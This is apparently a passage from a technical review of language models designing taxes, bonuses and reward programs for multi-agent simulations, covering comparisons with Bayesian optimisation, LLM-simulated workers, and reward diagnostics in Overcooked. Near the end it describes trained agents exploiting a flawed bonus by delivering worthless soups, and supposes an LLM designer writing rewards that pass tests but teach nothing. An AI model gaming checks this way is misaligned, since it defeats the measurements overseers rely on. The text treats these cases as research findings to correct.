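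The road network is a different problem, so its 150 rounds can't be compared directly with GPT-4o mini's 12 or 30 proposals. Mguni and colleagues proved convergence only for potential games, in which a single function tracks how each agent's reward changes when it switches policy. Harvest and Clean Up could be harder for a standard Gaussian process, which assumes that the payoff surface is smooth. In Harvest, the payoff drops suddenly once the first tax rate passes about 0.29, and in Clean Up it stays flat until the river is clean enough.

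Random search would have been an even simpler baseline, and in Harvest it might have done well. In the printed attempts, every setting with a first rate of 0.25 or less and upper rates of at least 0.30 produced 35 apples or more. On ε-greedy's grid, a random setting has this pattern with probability

6/21 × (15/21)² ≈ 0.15.

If the pattern holds across the grid, 12 random proposals would include at least one such setting about 85% of the time. GPT-4o mini also needed 12 proposals to settle. The calculation suggests that a decent harvest is fairly easy to get, though random search would need more trials to find the best of these settings.

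### Language models against Bayesian optimisation

Nobody seems to have compared the two on these three environments, but several recent studies have compared them on other problems. The broadest is *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, by Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026). In its "direct" condition, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash received a description of the task and the results so far, and replied with the next setting to try, much as in the tax experiments. In the "agentic" condition, it could also write and run code before choosing. Scores are normalised, and higher is better. The best result so far at each point in the search counts for 70% of the score, and the final result for 30%.

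| Task | Direct | Agentic | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 0.460 | 0.661 | 0.497 |
| Tuning machine-learning programs | 0.519 | 0.554 | 0.432 |
| Tuning databases | 0.388 | 0.525 | 0.531 |
| Placing parts on a chip | 0.465 | 0.544 | 0.527 |

The direct method did worse than Bayesian optimisation on three of four task types. It won on tuning machine-learning programs, where the settings have informative names and the model has presumably read a lot about them. When the same model used code, it won on three task types and nearly tied on the fourth. In one example, it fitted a simple model to earlier chip layouts and used the pattern to build a better layout. A tax designer could analyse its own history in a similar way, for instance by plotting harvests against the first tax rate.

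Chen and colleagues also tested stronger models with code on five tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.591, compared with 0.493 for Bayesian optimisation. Astra was ahead on every task, though by only 0.003 on chip placement. Each type of problem had a single task, so this is only a first indication that current models can beat the standard method.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for hyperparameter tuning. They gave each method 24 hours to choose 14 settings for training a small language model, with three seeds. The score measures prediction error, so lower is better, and the initial settings scored about 0.991. TPE, a relative of Bayesian optimisation, reached 0.9768. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model much weaker than the best current ones, chose settings from the results of earlier trials and reached only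 0.9904, worse than random search at 0.9873. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770, nearly level with TPE, but it could edit the training code freely instead of choosing 14 values.

The language model's small steps help explain its poor result. On a common scale, its consecutive trials were 0.057 apart on average, compared with 0.413 for TPE. It very rarely chose settings that ran out of memory, but it stayed in one small region for nearly 300 trials. This is the same weakness that Gasztowtt and colleagues saw in Clean Up, but over a much longer run.

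Differences in scoring may explain some of the disagreement between these two studies. Chen and colleagues score mostly on progress during the search, which favors methods that improve early. Ferreira and colleagues compare the best result after a full day, when a method that keeps learning has had time to catch up.

*Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization* (Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh, 2026) used a budget closer to that of the tax experiments, with 30 trials per run. On a smooth mathematical function with no description, Bayesian optimisation improved steadily while Llama 3.3 70B made erratic jumps. Using a single prompt both to set how much to explore and to choose the numbers, as in the tax experiments, gave unstable results. Splitting these jobs between two prompts worked better. The two-prompt version was competitive on tuning a machine-learning program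 and came close on a simulated robot that pushes objects, but on the smooth function it still treated slow progress as being stuck and started exploring when it should have continued.

Language models also tend to choose Bayesian methods when asked to select an algorithm. In *BBOWP-Bench* (2026), models read a problem description and picked an optimiser from a list. When the budget was small, they mostly chose Bayesian optimisation or close relatives such as TPE.

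### Combining the two

The two methods have different strengths, so several researchers have combined them. Chen and colleagues started the search with a language model and then passed its results to TuRBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation that concentrates on promising regions. This scored 0.570, well above TuRBO alone (0.475) but about the same as using the language model throughout (0.569), so the model helped mainly in the early trials.

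Ferreira and colleagues introduced Centaur, the hybrid that Redko and colleagues also tested. In 30% of trials, the language model receives the internal state of CMA-ES and can replace its proposal. Centaur reached 0.9739 with Claude Opus 4.6, the best average in the study. Even with a model of 0.8 billion parameters, it reached 0.9766, slightly better than TPE.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents URDP, the most relevant combination of a language model and an optimiser for reward design. The language model decides which events a robot's reward should include, and Bayesian optimisation sets their weights. When the language model set the weights instead, with the same number of simulations, performance fell on the tasks tested. The paper also examines Eureka, where the language model does both jobs. Eureka's rewards got worse during the search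 on 23% of one group of tasks, and in three quarters of those cases the model had changed only the weights. On one task it kept cycling through the same few values.

The benefits depend on how the language model and Bayesian optimisation are combined. Zeng et al. (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization with Large Language Models*, trained a model on the results of earlier searches and used it to suggest starting points for new ones. For database queries and antimicrobial peptides, a few suggestions often matched or beat a full search from scratch. This method needs many related tasks, which tax designers don't have; Zeng et al. used up to about 1,500. Agarwal et al. (2025), in *Searching for Optimal Solutions with LLMs via Bayesian Optimization*, used Bayesian optimisation to guide a model's prompts. This helped with a word puzzle and with designing molecules, but it was worse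 at finding programs than showing the model its best earlier attempts. They suspect that the numerical representation of the code didn't distinguish between similar programs.

Taxes and bonuses are already numbers, so they avoid that difficulty. In Clean Up, a language model could propose the first few settings, fix the bonus for "other actions" at zero, and leave the other two bonuses to Bayesian optimisation. The optimiser would try non-round values, such as a cleaning bonus of 2.75, as readily as round ones.

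## Setting taxes for simulated workers who are themselves language models

Gasztowtt and colleagues used language models to set incentives for small neural networks. In *LLM Economist*, the agents responding to the incentives are language models too. One model, the designer, sets income tax rates, and up to 100 others play workers who decide how many hours to work. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, for every role.

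### Workers that adapt through the prompt

Each worker has a fixed skill level that acts as an hourly wage, so its income before tax is skill times hours. The skill levels come from a curve fitted to 2023 US Census Bureau data. At each step, a worker chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. The program taxes its income and divides the revenue equally among all workers, as in Harvest.

A worker tries to maximize its utility, which combines money and effort:

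u = (ẑ^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − ψ·l^δ.

Here ẑ is income after tax and the refund, and l is hours worked. The constant η sets how quickly extra money loses its value, while ψ and δ set how unpleasant long hours are.

Each worker also has a persona, a short biography in its prompt. One is a 32-year-old startup founder who works more than 60 hours a week and sees higher taxes as "a punishment for success". In the "bounded" version of the simulation, the model judges whether someone with this persona would be satisfied with the current taxes. In one example, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 wanted to keep at least 65% of each extra dollar and pay less than 25% overall. It kept 68% and paid about 22%, so it was satisfied. Dissatisfied workers lose a fixed amount of utility. Language models also set this penalty, so that a tax one bracket away from what a worker wants halves its utility.

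These workers learn in context, as the designer does, whereas reinforcement learning would adjust their weights until they encoded a good response to the taxes. Their prompts contain a record of recent hours, incomes and taxes, and their choices change as the record changes. This avoids training and lets a biography written in plain English affect behaviour. But the models are slow to run. On eight graphics processors, a simulation with 100 workers took about four seconds per step, or more than three hours for a standard run of 3,000 steps.

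The prompts also contain some of the reasoning that workers would otherwise have to do themselves. In one example, a worker reads that its utility fell when it cut its hours, that 10 hours is therefore too few, and that it should work more. A worker that follows this advice moves towards the maximum of the researchers' formula, much as a simple search program would.

### What the designer maximizes

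The designer's payoff is social welfare, the sum of the workers' utilities with each one divided by that worker's income before tax:

SWF = Σᵢ uᵢ / zᵢ.

The division gives priority to the poor. A unit of utility counts five times as much for a worker earning $20,000 as for one earning $100,000.

However, the weights depend on current income, so the score can rise when a worker becomes worse off. Suppose a worker cuts its hours after a tax rise, and its income falls from 40,000 to 20,000 and its utility from 8,000 to 6,000. Its contribution to welfare rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Weights based on the fixed skill levels would avoid this.

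### The designer's loop

The designer starts from a flat tax or the current US rates. It then repeats the same steps every "tax year", which normally lasts 128 steps:

1. A program sends the designer the distributions of the workers' incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best past attempts.
2. The designer replies with a change for each tax bracket. The program cuts any change of more than 20 percentage points down to 20.
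3. The workers choose their hours under the new rates until the year ends.
4. The program calculates welfare and updates the store of best attempts.

A standard run lasts 3,000 / 128 ≈ 23 tax years, so the number of proposals the designer makes falls between the 12 that GPT-4o mini needed in Harvest and the 30 it needed in Clean Up. Because the yearly change in each rate is capped, the designer needs at least three years to raise a rate from 10% to 70%.

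The store is a replay buffer, the reinforcement learning term for saved experience that a learner reuses. Each record contains the state of the economy, the designer's action and the resulting welfare. The buffer keeps only the best results, whereas Gasztowtt and colleagues added every result to the history. Choosing the best of many noisy results favours lucky ones, so the program ranks the records by a running average of welfare.

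Early prompts encourage exploration by listing the best tax rates so far and instructing the designer to try different ones before settling. Later prompts encourage exploitation by instructing it to use what has worked. The researchers removed each cue in turn and measured welfare as a share of the best possible value.

| Cues in the designer's prompt | Share of best welfare |
|---|---|
| Both | 84.9% |
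| Exploitation only | 77.9% |
| Exploration only | 63.0% |

The designer still did fairly well without the exploration cue, perhaps because language models make small changes to good solutions anyway. Without the exploitation cue, it presumably kept trying new rates after finding good ones.

### Why the designer has to wait

Right after a tax change, the workers are still choosing hours that suited the old rates. If the designer measures welfare then, it attributes to the new taxes behaviour that the old ones produced. It therefore has to wait until the workers have adjusted.

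The researchers measured how long this takes. Just after a change, the workers' utility rose by more than 2,000 units per step on average. Within 120 steps, the changes in utility were no larger than random noise. The researchers also compared tax years of different lengths. In the table below, the third column is the second divided by the first.

| Steps per tax year | Steps in the run | Tax years in the run | Share of best welfare |
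|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

The paper's text describes the shortest years as 5 or 10 steps rather than 8 and 16, but in both versions the designer stalls below 65%. It had more chances to change the taxes with 8-step years than with 256-step years, so a lack of proposals can't explain the poor result. But the workers had much less experience in total. Gasztowtt and colleagues reset their workers between proposals, and this program doesn't, so some of the gain from longer years could come from the longer runs.

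Stronger models did better. In runs of 5,000 steps, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 97.8% of the best welfare and GPT-4o reached 98.2%, compared with 90.0% for Llama. The researchers seem to have changed the model for both the designer and the workers, so the improvement may come from a better designer, from workers that find their best hours more reliably, or both.

### The Saez formula

The main benchmark is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal tax rate, the rate on the next dollar, at each income z:

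T′(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e).

It comes from considering what happens when the rate rises slightly in a narrow band of incomes around z. Everyone who earns more than z pays a little more tax, which the government can hand out to the whole population. Those people are worse off, which matters less to the designer if they are rich. People inside the band keep less of each extra dollar, so they work less and pay less tax. At the best rate, these three effects cancel out.

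G is the value the designer places on a dollar for people who earn more than z, relative to a dollar for the average person. The number a is large if many people earn about z compared with the number who earn more. The elasticity e is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share of an extra dollar they keep rises by 1%.

For example, if G = 0.4, a = 2 and e = 0.25, the best rate is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. If people respond twice as strongly (e = 0.5), it falls to 0.6 / (0.6 + 1), or about 38%.

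Elasticity is the hardest of these to measure. *The AI Economist* (2020), the original paper on the learned tax planner, calls estimating it "highly non-trivial" in real economies. Elasticity also changes with the tax rates, which in turn depend on it. Saez's formula also assumes that a rate affects only the people in its own band. The formula is a useful check where it applies exactly. In one such case, a single-step economy, the AI Economist matched it, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

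### Results against Saez and US tax brackets

With bounded workers and the seven US brackets, the language model's taxes raised welfare by 93% over the current US rates, and the schedule labelled "Saez" raised it by 114%. The researchers couldn't estimate the single elasticity that the Saez formula needs in this case, so they made the "Saez" schedule by trying small changes to the language model's own schedule and keeping the best one. This local search raised welfare about 11% above the language model's result (2.14 / 1.93).

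A simpler test, with three brackets and workers without the satisfaction penalty, did use the Saez formula, with an elasticity estimated from small changes around the language model's solution. The Saez result was again better, and the language model came within 10–35% of it across both tests.

The paper's abstract nevertheless claims an improvement over Saez. *Simulating Tax Policy* (Kleiner, 2025), a Princeton thesis from the same project, also reports that the language model did better. The later results support the more modest claim that the language model found a good region of the tax schedule and a conventional method then improved on it. The same division of labour worked for the hybrids of language models and Bayesian optimization.

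Much of the 93% gain over US rates may come from matching the tax preferences in the personas. The penalty for dissatisfaction can halve a worker's utility, so a schedule that satisfies a dissatisfied worker can double that utility without changing the worker's income or hours. In a printed example, one worker's utility starts about 30,000 units below what it would be without the penalty and ends almost level with it. Reporting welfare with and without the penalty would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

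*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that taxes set by a language model outscored those set by Saez's formula. The study simulated 50 language-model households over 120 months and scored each tax system by equality times average wealth. The language model had no clear lead in the first 40 months but was ahead of both Saez's formula and the US rates after that. The untaxed economy had the lowest productivity and more than 10% unemployment. In Saez's model, taxes can only discourage work, so the simulated economy must contain some benefit of taxation, perhaps through consumer demand, and the formula is at a disadvantage because it leaves this benefit out.

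A designer may also do better if it can test taxes before setting them. In *Economic World Model* (2026), a language model that planned with a learned model of the economy achieved about 6% more welfare than one that set taxes directly.

### Letting the workers vote

In another version of *LLM Economist*, the workers elect the designer. At the end of each tax year, candidates publish platforms with proposed tax rates, and the workers vote to keep the current designer or replace it. One candidate promised lower rates in the middle brackets and a small increase above $1 million, reasoning that this would please startup founders without putting off teachers.

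With three workers, two kept electing each other and used their majority to pursue their own interests instead of the designer's goal of social welfare. Their utilities stayed around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower.

With 100 workers, the designer changed almost every year. Each new designer reset the tax schedule, so welfare jumped under a good policy and drifted under a bad one. The researchers report that this can beat a fixed optimal tax when workers want different things. Elections are also a form of exploration, since a new designer can propose rates far from the current ones. But a designer could get the same benefit by restarting its search from several schedules and keeping the best, without the risk that the next election would replace it.

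### What simulated workers can show about real ones

The case for such simulations is that governments can rarely experiment with income tax, and past data provide little evidence about taxes that nobody has tried. *LLM Economist* presents its simulation as a safe place to test policies first. Kleiner adds that language models can represent any preference that people can put into words. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, an early argument for the approach, reports that simulated people reproduced the broad results of several classic experiments.

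Kleiner acknowledges that an artificial tax game may be unlike anything in a model's training data, and therefore checks the simulation against an exact solution for two workers. The exact method tries every combination of 11 options for each bracket and each worker. Three brackets and two workers give 11⁵ = 161,051 combinations, but 100 workers would give 11¹⁰³, far too many to check. Agreement in the small case shows that the models can solve the game, but not that people would behave the same way.

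The elasticity of taxable income is the important quantity for setting these taxes. In an early draft of *What can LLMs tell us about the ETI?*, DeBacker and Ghenis (2026) asked models to play taxpayers whose marginal rate had changed by 5 percentage points. GPT-4o's answers implied an average elasticity of 0.364, within the range of 0.25 to 0.40 that they cite from studies of real taxpayers. GPT-4o mini's implied 1.280. In the example above, with G = 0.4 and a = 2, the best tax rate is 45% for GPT-4o's elasticity and 19% for GPT-4o mini's. The choice of model for the workers could matter more than the quality of the designer.

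GPT-4o's average elasticity was realistic, but oddly, income stayed about the same in 80.5% of its answers, so the rest had an average elasticity of about 1.9. The answer options partly explain this split. For someone whose tax rate rises from 22% to 27%, the smallest drop in income on offer counts as 6%, which already implies an elasticity of 0.94.

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho et al., 2026) compared newer models' answers with those of real US households in six surveys, including questions about responses to tax rebates, stimulus payments and job losses. On the numerical policy questions, Claude Fable 5.1 made 13.6% smaller errors than a forecast of no response. Across all numerical tasks, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, made 30% larger errors than a forecast of no change. Models of about that size are the cheapest way to simulate large populations.

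The best models also tended to overestimate the effects of policy. The median household said it would spend or donate 5% of a permanent 10% rise in income, while three leading models predicted 30–40%. On other questions, the models' answers varied too little. About half of the unemployed workers in one survey were still unemployed a month later, but the models predicted this for 94–100% of them. A tax designer that relied on such simulated workers could misjudge both the average response and how much people differ.

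Changing a policy in the prompt can also change the kind of person the model simulates. A worker facing a 70% tax rate might resemble someone from a different country or decade than one facing 20%, with different attitudes to work. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) found shifts of this kind in simulated experiments and recommends treating such experiments as observational studies by default. Describing each person in more detail reduced the shifts. But according to *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), added detail can make simulated people give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions.

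The personas in *LLM Economist* are exposed to this second problem because they mention taxes explicitly. A founder whose biography calls taxes a punishment will probably object to higher ones, but that attitude came from the researchers' prompt. The realistic spread of incomes doesn't show that the workers respond realistically either, because the researchers built it in through the skill levels. The simulation also draws each persona's characteristics separately, so it only roughly reproduces how age, education and occupation are correlated in the real population.

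Researchers could at least check whether a proposed tax schedule depends on how one model behaves. They could test the final schedule on workers run by several other models, with the tax opinions removed from the biographies, and see whether it still beats the current rates. They could also simulate a past tax reform and compare the workers' responses with those of real taxpayers.

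## Writing reward programs and dividing credit among teammates

A reward program gives the language model far more freedom than a short list of tax rates or bonuses, because the code determines which events earn points, under what conditions, and for whom. A bandit algorithm could in principle try every tax setting on a grid, but there are too many possible programs to list, so the designer has to guess which ones are worth training agents on.

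Code can also fail in ways that a tax rate can't. It may crash because it refers to a quantity that the simulation doesn't contain, or it may run without errors and reward the wrong behaviour.

A program that adds shaping rewards for a cooperating team also has to divide them among the teammates. This division is the reward's credit allocation. For example, if one teammate fetches an ingredient and another puts it in the pot, the program has to set how many points each gets.

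### The Eureka pattern

The standard loop for writing reward programs comes from research on single robots. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set it up as follows:

1. A script extracts the parts of the simulation's source code that define the robot's state and actions. The prompt contains this code and a short description of the task, but no existing reward.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently. Each has to return its separate terms as well as their total.
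3. A robot trains from scratch under each program that runs, and a fixed score measures how well it does the task.
4. The program with the highest score goes back into the prompt, along with a text summary of how the score and each term of the reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 revised programs, and the loop repeats. One search has five rounds.

Writing 16 programs at once protects against bugs. Even if 80% of programs crashed, all 16 would crash only about 3% of the time (0.8¹⁶). In practice, the first round always produced at least one program that ran.

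Ma and colleagues call the summary in step 4 "reward reflection". Unlike a low score alone, the values of the separate terms might show what is wrong with a reward, for instance that one term is so large that the others have little effect. When the researchers left these values out of the feedback, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

One of the printed programs rewards a robot hand for turning an object. The first draft adds the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, so the hand earns more by keeping its fingers away. A later draft replaces this distance, d, with exp(−10d), which is largest when a finger reaches the object. It also subtracts a penalty for fast spinning, but as printed, the penalty is greatest just above the speed limit and shrinks as the object spins faster. Mistakes like these are easy to miss in the code, so it makes sense to judge each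 program by training a robot with it.

GPT-4's rewards matched or beat the task designers' own on 24 of 29 tasks (83%), with an average improvement of 52%. But each search took 80 training runs (five rounds of 16 programs), and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task.

They also found that two rounds of 16 programs did better than 32 first drafts, so the feedback was useful. The smaller benefit in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* may be due to its much newer model, whose first drafts probably needed less improvement.

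### Adapting the loop to teams

*An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2025; published in a journal in July 2026) applies the pattern to truck platooning. Trucks save fuel by driving close behind one another in a platoon, but they have to be in the same place at the same time to form one. In a simulation of the Yangtze River Delta with 41 cities, 100 trucks coordinate by waiting in cities, changing speed, or both.

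Three of the six scenarios score the trucks on fuel savings alone. The other three use the share of the total distance that trucks drive in platoons, minus their relative delay. If the trucks drive 60% of the distance in platoons and their delays add 5% to the normal travel time, the score is 0.55.

The method, PCRD, makes GPT-4o answer questions about the simulation code before it writes any rewards. For example, GPT-4o must explain when two trucks count as a platoon and which variables relate to the goal. Wei and colleagues tested this step by generating 600 programs with the questions and 600 without. Only four programs written with the questions failed, all because of syntax errors such as a missing bracket, compared with 55 written without them, which failed mostly because they used variables that don't exist.

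PCRD also gives the model more specific instructions for revising a reward. In each round, the model must write one version with an added term, one with fewer or simpler terms, one with different weights, and one based on a new idea. Across 24 rounds in the six scenarios, the best revision changed the weights nine times, reduced or simplified the terms six times, used a new idea five times, and added a term four times. Revisions based on a new idea were best only in the first two rounds of a search.

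Scores can swing widely while a team is learning, so a high peak may be luck. PCRD discards a reward if the score didn't rise during training, or if it still varied at least half as much towards the end as at the start. It then picks the remaining reward with the highest peak.

The table compares the best scores under PCRD's rewards with those under human-written rewards and rewards from an adapted version of Eureka.

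| Score | Trucks can adjust | Human | Eureka | PCRD | PCRD against human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel savings | Waiting | 15,324 | 14,451 | 17,314 | +13.0% |
| Fuel savings | Speed | 11,018 | 10,594 | 10,656 | −3.3% |
| Fuel savings | Both | 11,115 | 10,009 | 11,904 | +7.1% |
| Platooning minus delay | Waiting | 0.6097 | 0.7150 | 0.7155 | +17.4% |
| Platooning minus delay | Speed | 0.3795 | 0.3839 | 0.4349 | +14.6% |
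| Platooning minus delay | Both | 0.3992 | 0.4365 | 0.4829 | +21.0% |

Wei and colleagues report an average improvement of 10% over the human rewards, but they didn't calculate all their percentages from the same baseline. If the human score is the baseline throughout, the average is about 12%. PCRD was well ahead of Eureka in four scenarios and nearly level in the other two. The researchers trained five times under each final reward, but they appear to have run each search only once, so another search could change the smaller gaps.

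Trucks that could both wait and change speed saved less fuel than trucks that could only wait, even though they could have followed the same plan. The extra options probably made the task harder to learn, and none of the rewards made up for that.

In *LAMARL* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes and reviews a reward program but never sees any training results. Thirty simulated robots must spread out evenly inside a shape, such as a letter of the alphabet, without colliding. The program gives a robot 1 point if it is inside the shape, is clear of its neighbours and has finished exploring the free space nearby, and 0 otherwise.

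The model also writes a prior policy, a set of simple movement rules that pull each robot towards the shape, push it away from its neighbours and match its motion to theirs. During training, each robot's policy maximizes

Q − α(a − a_prior)²,

where Q is the estimated future reward, a is the robot's action, a_prior is the action the rules would take, and α sets how strongly the rules count. The robot can depart from the rules if doing so earns enough extra reward.

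The robots covered 58.4% of the shape on average across 26 letters. They covered 58.2% with a carefully hand-designed control method, 56.3% when trained with a hand-written reward, and 54.1% when trained with a reward inferred from expert data. Results from a test with eight real robots were broadly consistent with these.

Only the language-model version had the prior policy, so the comparison doesn't show that its reward was better than the hand-written one. The movement rules seem to have helped a lot. For the letter R, training took 720 episodes with them and 1,360 without. For L and T, robots without the rules were still colliding after 4,000 episodes. Zhu and colleagues report an average increase in sample efficiency of 185.9%, but their formula divides the training time without the rules by the training time with them. Training without the rules therefore took about 1.9 times as long,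 so the increase was about 86%.

The method also depended heavily on its prompt, which included guiding questions and helper functions for the task. People still had to write these functions, which the model used to build the reward. In 200 attempts with the full prompt, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote a correct reward and prior policy 68.5% of the time. The success rate fell to 40% without the questions, 2.5% without the helper functions and 1% without either.

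### Credit from rankings

Neither of these studies tested how to divide credit. The trucks learned with QMIX, an algorithm that takes one reward for the whole team and estimates each member's contribution. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* that such methods struggle when rewards are rare. They used a language model's judgements to give each agent its own reward.

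In the LCA method, the language model reads descriptions of a situation before and after a step and ranks the two separately from each agent's point of view. If one agent has moved towards a switch that the team needs to press while its teammate has wandered off, the model can judge the step to be progress for the first and a setback for the second. With a single ranking for the whole team, the model would have to weigh the progress against the setback.

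A small neural network learns a score σᵢ that agrees with the rankings for agent i. The agent's reward is the change in that score:

rᵢ = σᵢ(o′) − σᵢ(o),

where o and o′ describe the situation before and after the step from that agent's viewpoint. This resembles potential-based shaping, but it leaves out the discount factor and gives an agent that stays still no reward, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

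Using score differences as rewards also limits the harm from contradictory rankings. If the model ranks the first situation higher in one reply and the second higher in the next, their scores end up close together and the reward is near zero. The agent then learns little from the step instead of learning the wrong thing.

Lin and colleagues tested LCA with three seeds on three tasks. In the first, two agents had to press two switches to open a door; in the second, two agents had to clear rubble and reach victims; and in the third, five pistons had to move a ball. With GPT-4o's rankings, the agents learned the door and rescue tasks faster than with hand-written rewards, and reached the best possible result. On the piston task GPT-4o did somewhat worse than two smaller models, apparently because it had trouble with the physics.

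A compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B reached the best result on the door task when it was asked about each pair of situations twice, but not when it was asked only once. The researchers also flipped 20% or 30% of a set of human-based rankings at random, and found that four rankings per pair worked much better than one. Random errors tend to cancel out, but a language model that misunderstands a task may make the same mistake every time.

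The prompts also contained a good deal of human advice. In the rescue task, they listed which piles of rubble blocked the way to a victim. In the door task, they included an instruction to assume that the teammate would make the best move, so that two agents wouldn't keep changing their plans in response to each other.

### Measuring what a reward favours

Rankings produce a separate reward for each agent, but the resulting scores are hard to inspect. In incentive-aware reward repair, Urgun and Gungor instead had a language model write readable code, and gave it measurements of what that code rewards and how it divides the credit. An earlier version of their paper used statistics from training runs, while the November 2026 version uses fixed tests of the reward program.

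In each step, agent i trains on

r̃ᵢ = r + clip(fᵢ, −c, c).

Here r is the task reward, which all teammates share, and fᵢ is the shaping reward that the program calculates for agent i. Clipping limits fᵢ to between −c and c, where c is 8 in the two cooking tasks and 1 in the third task. This stops a badly written program from swamping the task reward in a single step, but an agent can still collect a smaller bonus repeatedly.

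The diagnostic compares the reward for an action with the reward for staying put:

gap = fᵢ(action) − fᵢ(stay).

If the action is a mistake, such as starting to cook an incomplete recipe, the gap should be negative. A positive gap means that the reward program encourages the mistake. The researchers choose the test situations in advance, and each test only runs the reward program, so it can reveal a problem before any agents train.

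The language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, drafts reward programs, receives their measurements and can test drafts in short learning probes before submitting them for full training. It submits two programs in each of two rounds. The program that leads to the highest task return wins, regardless of its gaps. If the gaps decided the winner, the model could produce a reward that scored well on every test but taught the agents nothing.

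The learning algorithm is a version of MAPPO, a common method for training cooperating teams. It keeps a separate reward for each agent, so how a reward program divides credit can affect what each agent learns.

### Results in three tasks

Two of the tasks come from Overcooked-AI, a cooking game in which two chefs make and deliver soup. In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter separates the chefs. One is the supplier, who alone can reach the ingredients and has to pass them to the other, the cook. In Asymmetric Advantages, either chef can make soup alone, but each is closer to some of the things needed to make and deliver it. The third task is Level-Based Foraging, in which two agents collect food and sometimes have to work together on the same item.

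Urgun and Gungor compared five conditions: the task reward alone, a manual reward, the Eureka pattern, and their own designer with and without the diagnostic. Each of the three searches used GPT-6.1 Sol and the equivalent of at most six full training runs. The Eureka pattern used its six runs for two rounds of three programs. Their designer used four for its submitted programs and could use the other two for up to eight probes, each a quarter of a full run. The researchers then trained new agents under each final reward with five seeds that none of the searches had used.

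| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging | Foraging episodes with all food collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 ± 0.316 | 46.0% |
| Manual | 65.6 ± 32.7 | 194.8 ± 113.0 | 0.664 ± 0.215 | 43.3% |
| Eureka pattern | 65.1 ± 15.4 | 345.3 ± 25.8 | 0.742 ± 0.330 | 60.0% |
| Designer without diagnostic | 37.3 ± 36.2 | 372.1 ± 33.2 | 0.747 ± 0.212 | 52.7% |
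| Designer with diagnostic | 87.2 ± 27.4 | 380.4 ± 37.6 | 0.882 ± 0.069 | 75.3% |

The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds. In Foraging, neither the Eureka pattern nor the designer without the diagnostic found a reward that passed a check on a second development seed, so the table shows the best reward each found.

The diagnostic made little difference in Asymmetric Advantages, where the designer inferred without it that the reward should distinguish between complete and incomplete recipes.

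In Foraging, the diagnostic revealed a clear fault in the manual reward. An agent earned 0.056 on average for approaching its nearest food when this moved the team away from its common target, but only 0.031 for progress towards the target. The repaired reward changed these values to −0.010 and 0.086. The manual reward had sped up early learning without improving the final result. The repaired reward improved both, and the agents' results varied much less between seeds.

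In Forced Coordination, the designer with the diagnostic led by these margins:

- 21.6 points over the manual reward (95% confidence interval −8.8 to 50.3)
- 22.1 points over the Eureka pattern (2.5 to 41.7)
- 49.9 points over the same designer without the diagnostic (5.9 to 93.9)

The lead over the manual reward could therefore be due to chance. The lead over the Eureka pattern is about one valid soup per episode.

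The diagnostic's lead over the Eureka pattern narrowed when the researchers trained the same agents for twice as long. The final return was 168.0 with the diagnostic's reward and 163.1 with the Eureka pattern's, a difference of 4.9 (−13.7 to 28.0). Without the diagnostic it was 101.9, because two of the five runs earned almost no return. The intervals for all three comparisons now included zero. The evidence that agents learned faster with the diagnostic's reward is stronger. Averaged over the longer training, the return was 88.5 with that reward and 75.9 with the Eureka pattern's, a difference of 12.6 (4.8 to 18.5).

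These intervals show how much the results vary when agents train several times under the same reward, but not how much the rewards would vary if the designer searched again, because each search ran only once. The variation between training runs is itself large. In a later test with a different set of five seeds, the winning reward averaged 68.1 instead of 87.2, barely above the manual reward's 65.6.

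The searches in Forced Coordination also had different starting points. The Eureka pattern began with the manual reward and ended at about the same return. The designers with and without the diagnostic both began with the game's native shaping bonuses, under which the chefs hardly ever made a valid soup. The comparison between these two is the cleanest of the three because they shared a starting point.

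### Worthless soups

The native shaping gives a chef 5 points for picking up a cooked soup, even if the soup has too few ingredients to be worth anything, and doesn't discourage the chef from cooking an incomplete recipe. In 150 test episodes, chefs trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups. All were invalid, and 386 contained a single onion. Clipping couldn't have prevented this, because the bonus of 5 is below the limit of 8.

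The diagnostic shows the problem as a gap of +5 for picking up an invalid soup. The table shows how the designer repaired the reward. Each return comes from a single training run, and all runs use the same development seed.

| Reward | Gap for invalid cooking | Gap for invalid pickup | Return | Invalid soups per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native shaping | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Round 1: penalties for both mistakes | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
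| Round 1: shared credit for placing ingredients | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| Round 2: pickup gap corrected | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 | 0.07 |
| Round 2: pickup gap corrected, supplier credited for valid soups | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

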